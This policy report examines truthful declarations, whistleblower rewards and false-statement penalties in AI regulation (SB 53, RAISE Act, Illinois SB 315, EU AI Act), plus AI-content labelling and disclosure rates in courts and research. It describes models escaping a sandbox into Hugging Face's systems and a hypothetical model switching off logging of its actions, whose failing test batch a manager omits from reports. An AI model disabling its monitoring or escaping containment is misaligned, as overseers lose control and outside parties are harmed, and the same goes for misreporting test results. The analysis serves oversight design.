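# Honest declarations, whistleblower rewards and penalties for false statements in the oversight of AI

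## Why oversight of AI depends on what developers say

Governments that oversee artificial intelligence (AI) get most of their information about it from the companies they oversee. The company that trains an AI model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is its developer. An operator is a company or person that uses a model or offers it to others, whether or not they trained it. Developers and operators tell public bodies what their systems can do, what risks they pose and what has gone wrong, and in some places they must also say which texts and images AI generated. Such a statement is a declaration when the speaker has a duty to be truthful. A false declaration is untrue or misleading on a point that matters, and a company can make one by leaving something out.

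Tax offices also rely on what people report, but they can partly check a worker's return against the figures the employer sent in. Nobody outside an AI developer keeps a second set of figures to check the developer's against.

### What developers know and regulators do not

A developer tests its models before release, and often during training, to find out whether they could break into computer networks, escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Outsiders usually see only a summary of the results in a system card, the document published with a new model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which examines outside assessment at leading AI companies, these cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about how they worked. Developers have much more detailed material than this. When METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed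 Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, Anthropic provided an unredacted copy and a draft review by one of its internal teams, and key employees answered METR's questions.

Developers also know when a training run begins, how much computing power it takes and what data goes in. Regulators need the computing figure even to know whom the law covers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a regulator can demand information only from companies within its jurisdiction, but may need that information to establish jurisdiction. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies the developers but not the models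 they are running.

Outsiders know least about the models that a developer uses inside its own business to write code, produce training data or run experiments. They can learn about a product on sale even if its maker publishes nothing, because customers complain, researchers test it and competitors take it apart. Internal use provides no such evidence, as Kwon and Casper stress, and some internal versions lack the safeguards of the public ones and comply with any request. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what an outsider would want to know, including how long the models work without a human steering them and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. It also notes that a developer might prefer not to answer, because competitors could learn its plans and an admission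 that models work with little supervision could attract the regulator's attention.

Near misses, events that could have done harm but did not, can leave evidence that only the developer holds. In 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. That incident had a victim outside OpenAI, but if the models had failed at the last barrier, the only traces would have been in OpenAI's own logs.

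### Why inspectors cannot look at everything

A regulator might try to inspect AI developers itself instead of relying on their declarations. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) call for a similar arrangement for AI, in which independent evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees. They describe two assessments of this type. In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the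 analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

On-site work produces findings, but three weeks of it covered only part of one safeguard at one company. Internal AI systems are also harder to track than a reactor, which stays in one place and changes slowly. They may receive further training every day and split into variants with different tools and permissions. Kwon and Casper doubt that even quarterly reports can keep up with these changes.

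Outside the laboratory, AI is used on too large a scale for regulators to check everything it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, which makes comprehensive testing before release very difficult. Checking outputs one at a time is even harder. Elon Musk has said that Grok, the model built by Musk's company xAI, will go through more than 100 million posts and videos a day to choose what users see, which is more than any agency could review.

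Inspectors need access as well as capacity. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily let METR examine their most capable internal models for a pilot study, reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An inspector with a legal right of entry would be in a stronger position, but would still have to sample and to rely on what the company said about itself to decide where to start.

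### The path of one bad test result

Suppose that Northmoor, a developer of the most capable AI models, has revenue of more than $500 million a year, which makes it a large developer under California's SB 53. It must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In its framework, Northmoor promises not to let any model work unsupervised inside the company if the model switches off the logging of its actions in more than 5% of test runs. In March, a researcher gives a new model 200 coding tasks, and the model switches off the logging in 18 of them, or 9%.

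Northmoor could have avoided the result by skipping the test, which would have left it with nothing to declare, or by running an easy version. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warned in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously.

Northmoor did test its model. A manager now objects that the instructions were ambiguous, has them reworded and orders another 200 runs. This time the model switches off the logging in 4 of them, or 2%, and only that figure appears in the internal report. The rewording may be reasonable, but leaving out the first batch is harder to justify, because the two batches together give 22 failures in 400 runs, or 5.5%, which is still over the limit.

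SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The law's list of such incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception in an evaluation designed to bring it out. Northmoor's test was designed to do that, so the 15-day deadline does not apply.

That leaves the summary of internal risk assessments that a large developer sends to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself. Northmoor writes in its summary that the model "remained within the limits of our framework". The office receives that sentence but not the 400 logs. Kwon and Casper complain that, under the California and New York laws, officials have to take such descriptions at face value.

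The public may see nothing, because a developer must publish a transparency report on a model only when it makes the model available to others, and Northmoor is keeping this one in-house. If it sells the model later, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

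The false declaration in this story is the sentence in the quarterly summary. SB 53 forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Running a weak test, or none, might breach other duties but would not have been a lie. A rule against lying therefore covers what a company knows and misstates, but does much less about what it deliberately avoided finding out.

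### A duty, a penalty, an insider and a checker

As things stand, Northmoor's sentence is fairly safe. Four things together could make it dangerous to write.

The first is a duty to declare that is specific enough for a breach to be clear. The phrase "within the limits" leaves room for argument about which runs counted. If Northmoor had to state how many runs it made and how many failed, leaving out the first 200 would make its declaration clearly false.

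How strongly a penalty deters a company from lying depends on the size of the penalty and the detection probability, written *p*, which is the chance that someone discovers the false declaration and the authorities penalise it. A large fine with a tiny *p* may deter less than a modest fine that is nearly certain. Some enforcement systems also offer a self-reporting discount, a lower penalty for a company that admits a violation before anyone discovers it.

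Northmoor's researcher saw the 18 failures and knows what became of them. A whistleblower is a person who reports an organisation's wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, and the information they report is a tip. At present the researcher could lose a lot by speaking up, because the company may respond with retaliation, which is dismissal, harassment or other harm done to a whistleblower for reporting. The law can forbid retaliation and provide compensation for what the whistleblower lost, such as pay or company shares. A reward is money that a whistleblower receives because the tip led to a penalty, and it is often a share of that penalty. It goes further than compensation because it can leave the whistleblower better off than if they had stayed silent.

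Last, someone has to check what developers declare. An audit compares a developer's declarations with its records or systems. If a developer reported 200 runs for March but its logs showed 400, an auditor who opened the logs would find the discrepancy. Telling a sound tip from a mistaken or malicious one takes the same skill. Checking can also show that a declaration is poorly supported without being false. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. Using non-public material, METR concluded in the original version of its review that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. This was a criticism of the report's argument and did not accuse Anthropic of lying.

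Removing any one of these measures makes the others much less effective. A prosecutor can do little with a tip about a vague declaration, and an auditor without a tip may spend the visit checking the wrong logs.

### From "responsible reporting" to "trust but verify"

In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers report on their models, the risks, the safeguards and any near misses. The main American reporting requirement at the time was an executive order by President Biden, which the government has since rescinded. Under the proposal, commercially sensitive details of development would go only to governments. Information on risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed their own reports. To encourage candour, they suggested removing names from some reports and protecting companies from liability that arose from taking part. If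 reporting became compulsory, they wanted legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, with independent auditors to help detect it.

A fair part of this is now law. SB 53 penalises false statements, and its confidential summaries of internal risk follow the idea of telling governments more than the public. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also publish a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information on critical safety incidents, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. Illinois has added a yearly independent audit of large developers. The California act does not include the exchange of information among developers or the protection from liability. It also leaves out most near misses, since an amendment narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly.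 The deception item that Northmoor escaped is an exception because it requires no injury.

In September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The reason for trusting developers is that they have the fullest information about their models. The case for verifying what they say rests partly on how companies in other industries have behaved. Tobacco companies campaigned to make the science on smoking look doubtful while their own research confirmed that it was harmful. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, but the company publicly called such projections uncertain.

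The two notorious cases show that a company may hold decisive evidence for decades without the public benefiting from it. They cannot show how often companies deceive, and Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI companies of the same motives. They also cite a 2024 index of how much leading AI developers disclose, on which the developers averaged 31% for the measures they take against risks and 15% for the effects of their models in use. As a remedy, Bommasani and colleagues propose publication backed by whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting harmful events. Third-party evaluation is useful even when developers are honest, because they do not fully understand their own models and can declare only what they have found out.

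*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as this approach put into practice. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies have the power to verify their claims. The report presents the law as an answer to an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, and one that waits may be unprepared for serious harm, but declarations produce evidence in the meantime.

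Critics dispute how much verification the law provides. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Kwon and Casper likewise found no independent mechanism for checking the summaries. The critics seem to be right, since an office that cannot tell which statements are false can make little use of a power to pursue them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California must strengthen its arrangements for evaluation and assessment. For now, some of the verification depends on promises. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, as Charnock and colleagues report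 in their study of embedded assessments.

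## Deciding what developers must declare

Northmoor could write that its model "remained within the limits of our framework" because the law let it choose the wording. Anyone designing a duty to declare has to decide who must declare what, when and to whom. They also have to decide whether the public may read the declaration, and what a company must have known before an untrue statement counts as a breach.

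Four sets of rules for the most capable models differ on what developers must declare. Three are state laws: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315. The fourth is the European Union's AI Act, together with a Code of Practice that explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act, as METR notes in a comparison of the four sets of rules last updated in July 2026.

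The California, New York and Illinois laws share whole paragraphs. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois act as modelled largely on the other two. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that New York's governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, which brought the RAISE Act close to California's wording. The remaining differences between the three texts are sometimes only a word or two, but they can determine how much a developer has to reveal.

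### Who declares

New York and Illinois use the same thresholds as California for computing power and revenue, and all three count later fine-tuning towards the computing total. A developer below the revenue threshold only has to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and need not mention tests or risks. An operator that only uses someone else's model does not have to declare anything under these acts.

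The EU threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and the European AI Office can exempt a model above it or include one below it. With a fixed number, companies know in advance whether the law covers them, but a dangerous model that took less computing power to train is left out. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the state's definitions. Among other things, it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws.

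Illinois and New York also require large developers to identify themselves. From January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, three contacts, and everyone who owns at least 5% of the company if it is privately held, or at least 50% if it is publicly traded. Developers must renew the statement every year in Illinois and every two years in New York.

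None of these items concerns safety. The statement gives officials someone to call after an incident, but doesn't cover which models the company is running or what they can do. Under both acts, the statement must contain all the information the agency requires, so the agency may be able to ask for more.

### What they declare

Much of what a developer must declare builds on its frontier AI framework. State law requires the framework to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards against that risk, cybersecurity and the developer's own use of its models. The developer decides what to promise on each topic, and the state can then penalise it for breaking those promises.

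This gives developers a reason to promise little. Northmoor took a risk by writing down a limit of 5%. If it had written "we monitor attempts to switch off logging and respond appropriately", it could hardly have breached its framework, and a claim that it had complied would have been very hard to disprove.

The obvious remedy is to require more detail. The version of SB 53 that legislators considered in July 2025 required developers to describe their procedures "in specific detail" and to state how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The enacted version requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic, and Illinois copied that wording. New York's amending bill, printed by the New York State Senate (2026), requires the developer to describe "in detail"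 how it "handles" each topic. The New York act takes effect in January 2027, so nobody yet knows how much more developers will disclose under this wording.

When a large developer releases a model, the state laws require it to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The July version of SB 53 went further by requiring the developer to disclose how much time and access the evaluators had, whether they were independent and what limits the developer put on their freedom to report. Without those details, "an outside group tested the model" could describe a month with full access or an afternoon with the public version. The July version also required the developer to explain its reasoning if it released a model that would pose a catastrophic risk.

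Before putting a model on the European market, a signatory to the EU Code sends the AI Office a report that describes the model's architecture and capabilities, explains how the signatory assessed the risks and justifies why they are acceptable. Illinois also requires published summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". If developers include figures in these summaries, software could compare them across models.

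For models in internal use, California, New York and Illinois require a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, so a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. It might then be in breach of its framework, but only if it had committed to an assessment there. California lets the developer choose any reasonable schedule for the summaries, but in New York and Illinois the agency must agree to it.

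| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Framework | Public; how the developer "approaches" each topic | Public; "in detail" | Public; as in California | To the AI Office; public summary only where needed for managing risk |
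| Report on a released model | Public summaries | Public summaries | Public summaries, machine-readable | Full report to the AI Office before release; public summary only where needed |
| Internal use | Confidential summary every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Same, but the office must agree to another schedule | Same, but the agency must agree to another schedule | METR lists no separate report |
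| Serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | European AI Office |

### When the deadline starts

The event that starts a reporting deadline matters more than the deadline's length. In California a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, but the act does not define discovery. In Illinois a developer has 72 hours after learning enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. New York uses the same test, but the deadline also starts if the developer formally determines that there has been an incident.

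Suppose that on day 1 an engineer at Northmoor notices that a model in daily use may have tampered with its monitoring. By day 3 the evidence supports a reasonable belief that it did, but the company's investigators do not confirm it until day 21. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due by day 6. In California, Northmoor could argue that it discovered the incident only on day 21 and so has until day 36. On that reading, a slower investigation would postpone the deadline further, which gives a company that does not want to report a reason to delay. In all three states, companies have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

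Early reports will contain more mistakes. The state laws let developers correct them in an amended report but do not require one. The original report needs only a date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement". In California and New York, it must also say whether the incident involved internal use. The EU Code sets deadlines by type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must include an analysis of the root cause.

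The European sequence is better for catching false declarations because the company does not have to guess at causes in the first few days, and investigators get a series of dated statements to compare.

### Who gets to read it

The states publish frameworks and model reports but exempt internal-use summaries and incident reports from public records requests. In the EU, most of the material goes to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

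There are good reasons to keep declarations confidential. A description of how a model got round its monitoring might help someone else do the same, and companies may write more frankly for a few officials than for their competitors. But confidentiality also means that fewer people can notice a lie. Northmoor's researcher knows about the 18 failures, but may never see the sentence in the quarterly summary that left them out. If Northmoor had to publish the summary, everyone who worked on the test could compare it with what they remembered.

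SB 53 would originally have required developers to publish their assessments of internal use. The final act instead requires them to send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. Only the Attorney General can sue over a false statement, but the provision letting the office forward incident reports to other parts of government does not mention these summaries. New York's act lets its office forward both incident reports and summaries, and directs it to consider sending them to the Attorney General. A rule could also split the declaration, making the number of tests and failures public while keeping the methods confidential.

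### What counts as a false statement

SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have carried out and complied with their frameworks. The act does not define "materially", but in law it usually means that the point has to matter, so a wrong release date would rarely qualify. "Misleading" extends the ban to statements that are literally accurate but leave a false impression. The clause is not limited to documents that the act requires, so it appears to cover blog posts and interviews too.

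The ban exempts statements that a developer made "in good faith" and that were "reasonable under the circumstances". If Northmoor's staff tested a model carefully and a later method showed that they had underestimated its abilities, the exception would protect their earlier statement. If a manager sincerely believed the model was safe but had ignored three warnings from the testing team, good faith alone would not be enough. If the company deliberately hid the first 200 runs, it would fail the good-faith condition. The company is therefore liable for carelessness as well as for lying, but not for a mistake that a careful company could have made. SB 53 does not specify who has to prove good faith, although its section on retaliation does specify the burden of proof.

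New York's original RAISE Act banned falsehoods and misleading omissions in a developer's required documents only if the developer made them "knowingly", as the National Law Review reported. Explicitly covering omissions was an advantage, but prosecutors would have had to prove what the company knew, and executives could have protected themselves by not asking. The amended act uses California's wording, as does Illinois's act. In all three states the civil penalty applies only to large developers, so the ban covers smaller ones but carries no fine for them.

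The EU rule is closer to a duty to answer questions honestly. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request.

California added its exception late. In July 2025 the ban had none, though it did not yet mention compliance with frameworks. Lawmakers then rewrote the bill on the Assembly floor. When it returned to the privacy committee for a hearing on 11 September, the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, called it "substantially amended", according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the exception among more than a dozen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Other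 changes removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine.

It is unclear who asked for the exception. The San Francisco Public Press investigated who was behind the September amendments, mainly because of their effect on whistleblower protection. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, could not recall the details. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener's office. Wiener's spokesman confirmed that the senator had talks with TechNet, a trade group representing AI companies, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance".

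The exception for statements made in good faith probably did less damage than the loss of detail elsewhere in the bill. The science of testing AI models is young, so companies will make honest errors, and a company that could be fined for each one would say as little as possible. But companies can most easily claim good faith when their statements are vague, and the same round of drafting removed much of the detail that would have made those statements precise.

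### Rewriting a vague claim

Northmoor's summary can serve as a test. The model failed 18 of the first 200 runs and 4 of the 200 runs with reworded instructions. The limit was a 5% failure rate. Here are four ways to report these results, from vague to precise.

| What Northmoor writes | What would prove it false | What it can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| "The model remained within the limits of our framework." | Agreement on which limits and which runs counted, then the results | The test, the failures and the first batch |
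| "The model switched off logging in 2% of test runs, below our limit of 5%." | Results showing another rate, if Northmoor cannot say that it meant only the second batch | The number of runs, the first batch and the rewording |
| "In 200 runs of our logging test in March, the model switched off logging 4 times." | The logs of those 200 runs | The first batch and the rewording |
| "In March we ran our logging test on this model 400 times. It switched off logging in 18 of 200 runs with the original instructions and 4 of 200 with reworded ones. We made no other runs." | One unreported run, or one miscounted failure | Whether the test was too easy, and whether staff use a different version of the model |

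The third version looks scientific and is literally true, so an official could challenge it only as misleading, and Northmoor would reply that it had honestly considered the first batch defective. The fourth version reports both batches, so readers can calculate the combined rate of 5.5% and ask whether the rewording was justified. If Northmoor left a run out of that version, it could hardly defend the wrong count as a reasonable difference of opinion.

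The final sentence, "We made no other runs", is the most valuable part. A model that switches off logging in 9% of runs has a 0.91²⁰, or about 15%, chance of getting through 20 runs without doing so. A developer that tests it in ten batches of 20 has a 1 − (1 − 0.15)¹⁰, or roughly 80%, chance of getting at least one batch with no failures. It could then report "no failures in 20 runs" and still comply with a rule that only requires accurate figures. A rule that requires developers to declare every run would prevent this.

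Even the fourth version can be proved false only if the evidence survives. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers what a developer redacts from published documents, but not test logs. A rule that requires developers to declare the number of runs also needs to require them to keep the logs. Otherwise, a company could delete the logs from the first batch, and its researcher would have only their memory as evidence.

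Precise questions also have drawbacks. A form with questions about logging tests will miss a danger that nobody had thought of when officials wrote it, and developers may concentrate on the numbers they have to report. Precise questions therefore work best alongside the broad ban on misleading statements, which still applies to matters the form doesn't cover.

None of the state laws clearly requires the fourth version. They require summaries, and even in New York's law the words "in detail" apply to the framework, not to test results. But New York's office can make regulations, and may consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could require counts of all runs without a new act.

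### What Congress might require

A federal law could change these duties or add to them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan, among others, backed the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traced it to a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act would require familiar declarations: model cards (short published descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors wanted uniform national standards to replace differing state rules.

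The definitions could matter more than the list of documents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the earlier draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, so it would have covered more near misses. But it left out models that deceive their developers to escape control.

Congress could also go beyond declarations. It could require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, in which case the developer would presumably have to submit its evidence first. It could also put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could compare what a developer declares with what its staff are seeing.

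Under SB 53 a developer can say very little about a model and still release it. If it needed approval first, officials could refuse to accept a sentence like Northmoor's, and saying too little could cost the developer months of sales. But requiring approval would also make a favourable test result, whether true or false, worth far more to the company.

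## Declaring that a text, image or song was made with AI

A large developer may send California only four summaries of internal risk a year, but anyone who posts a video, files a legal brief or submits a research paper may have to declare whether AI helped to make it. This question is simpler than the ones Northmoor faced, but the answer is harder to check, because a finished paragraph usually has no record of who or what wrote it, unlike Northmoor's test runs, which left logs.

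### What the EU and China require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for the companies that supply AI systems and the operators that use them. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* explains that suppliers must put a machine-readable mark in whatever their systems generate, unless the tool only assists with editing. Operators must disclose that they used AI when they publish a deepfake (a convincing fake) of a real person, or AI-generated text on a matter of public interest that no editor has approved. So a newspaper doesn't have to tell its readers that AI wrote an article if an editor approved it. The disclosure duty is lighter for satire, fiction and art.

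These rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that postponed other parts of the Act, did not change that date, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. It gave suppliers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their outputs, but gave operators no extra time. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice finalised by the European Commission in June can rely on it to show that they comply.

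Article 50 addresses operators in general, not platforms specifically, so it leaves open what a video site should do when an uploader declares nothing. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, cover that case. Companies that offer AI generation must put a hidden label in each file's metadata, giving the company's name or code and a reference number. Many outputs also need a label that people can see or hear. Users who post AI content must declare it, and platforms must give them a way to do so. The platform then checks the file and adds a notice for viewers.

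| What the platform has to go on | What the notice tells viewers |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the uploader declares AI | It might be AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated |
| None of these | Nothing |

An uploader who wants to hide the use of AI wants the content to fall in the last row. The measures forbid anyone to delete labels maliciously or to supply tools for doing so. However, users can ask an AI service for a copy without the visible label. The service must first make clear that the user is now responsible for labelling the content, and it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

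Whether a platform notices undeclared AI material depends on how hard it looks. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* quotes an official at China's internet regulator as saying that the rules do not make detection mandatory, partly to keep costs manageable. Some platforms check anyway, including Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app, which tags suspected AI material when its creator has not declared it, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025).

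The weakness is that an honest uploader gets nearly the same notice as a silent one who is caught. Suppose a notice reduces a video's audience by 20% and the platform detects half of the undeclared AI videos. Honest uploaders lose 20% of their viewers, while silent ones lose 10% on average. Uploaders therefore do better by staying silent, unless those who are caught also face a penalty large enough to offset the chance of escaping detection. The measures leave penalties to other laws.

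### What lawyers must certify

Some American courts require filers to sign a declaration about their use of AI. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a federal judge's standing order in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, requires every filing to end with a certificate stating either that the filer used no generative AI or that a human personally checked whatever it drafted. Another order from the same court, the *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, requires people who deny using AI to do so "after diligent inquiry and under penalty of perjury". Yeary (2026) lists similar requirements from judges in New York, Pennsylvania and California.

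Courts in Florida's Miami-Dade and Broward counties have required lawyers to disclose AI use in their filings since January 2026. They can respond to breaches by striking out the filing, imposing a fine, holding the lawyer in contempt or referring them for discipline, according to the Jacksonville Daily Record's *Courts have their eyes on artificial intelligence*. Lawyers are not meant to be penalised for admitting that they used AI. Benjamin, a Miami-Dade county judge, stresses in *AI Disclosures in Court Filings* that courts are not prohibiting it. The Western District of North Carolina instead required a certificate that AI had not helped to prepare the brief, as Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reported. Even a lawyer who had used AI carefully could not truthfully sign that certificate.

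Courts can enforce a lawyer's certification that a human checked the citations much more easily than a certification that no AI was used. The other side can discover a nonexistent case in minutes, but if every citation is sound, probably nobody will ever know that the lawyer used AI. Certifying that the citations were checked also adds little, since lawyers already had to make sure that their filings were accurate. That may be why some courts have lost interest. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* describes a certificate that the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit proposed in November 2023. The court then decided against it. Judge Fuentes withdrew an earlier order as no longer necessary and slightly burdensome.

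### How many researchers declare their use of AI

Research publishing offers the best evidence on how often people declare their use of AI, because anyone can compare authors' declarations with signs of AI in their papers. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, looked at 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had a policy on AI, and that nearly all of these policies required disclosure. They then searched 75,172 full papers published since 2023 and found 76 (0.1%) in which the authors declared using AI in writing.

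He and Bu estimated actual use from adjectives, because AI models use certain ones more often than people do. They treated each group of abstracts as a mix of human and AI writing and calculated which mix best fitted the adjectives in it. In early 2025 the estimated AI share was about 40 times the disclosure rate, which had risen to 0.43%. AI use grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. The method cannot identify individual papers. It also cannot separate a grammar check from ghostwriting, so the estimated AI share probably includes work by many authors who thought they had nothing to declare.

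The figure of 0.1% is also likely to be too low, because He and Bu mostly had access to open-access papers. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) sampled 12,866 engineering articles, including some from subscription journals, and found a disclosure in 3.7% of those from 2025. Of the 98 articles with a statement, 79 came from Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration on AI. In 2025 the rate was 7.0% at Elsevier, 1.4% at Wiley and zero at the American Chemical Society. Elsevier's rate is probably higher because people are more likely to disclose AI use when asked directly, not because its authors are more honest.

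Many researchers do not declare their use of AI, even when disclosure is compulsory. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) found declarations in 5.7% of manuscripts, although surveys suggest that 28% to 76% of researchers use AI. These figures are not directly comparable, because a researcher who uses AI may not use it on every paper. At the American Association for Cancer Research, fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI even though the publisher made disclosure compulsory, according to a *Nature* report quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025).

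Other researchers ran detectors on individual papers. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) covers the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*, and *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) covers economics working papers. The highest declaration rates come from computer science, where *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examines the conferences ICLR and EMNLP.

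| Study | Sample | Evidence of AI use | Who declared it |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 papers since 2023 | Adjectives in groups of abstracts | 0.1% of papers |
| Cokyasar | 12,866 engineering articles, 2015–2025 | Words that AI models overuse | 3.7% of articles from 2025 |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 manuscripts sent to 49 BMJ Group journals | Earlier surveys of researchers | 5.7% of manuscripts |
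| Wolfrath and colleagues | 7,251 medical articles, 2022 to March 2025 | Commercial detector | 3.1% of the 195 flagged articles |
| Fourie | Economics papers since 2023, from 24 series | Detector trained on economics prose | About one in eight flagged papers |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026; 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | None | 64% at ICLR; 40% at EMNLP |

### How detector errors affect the estimates

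A detector can raise a false alarm about human writing, which makes an innocent author look like one who is hiding something. It can also miss AI writing, which drops a silent author from the count. If both error rates are known, a simple correction gives the true share of AI-assisted papers:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

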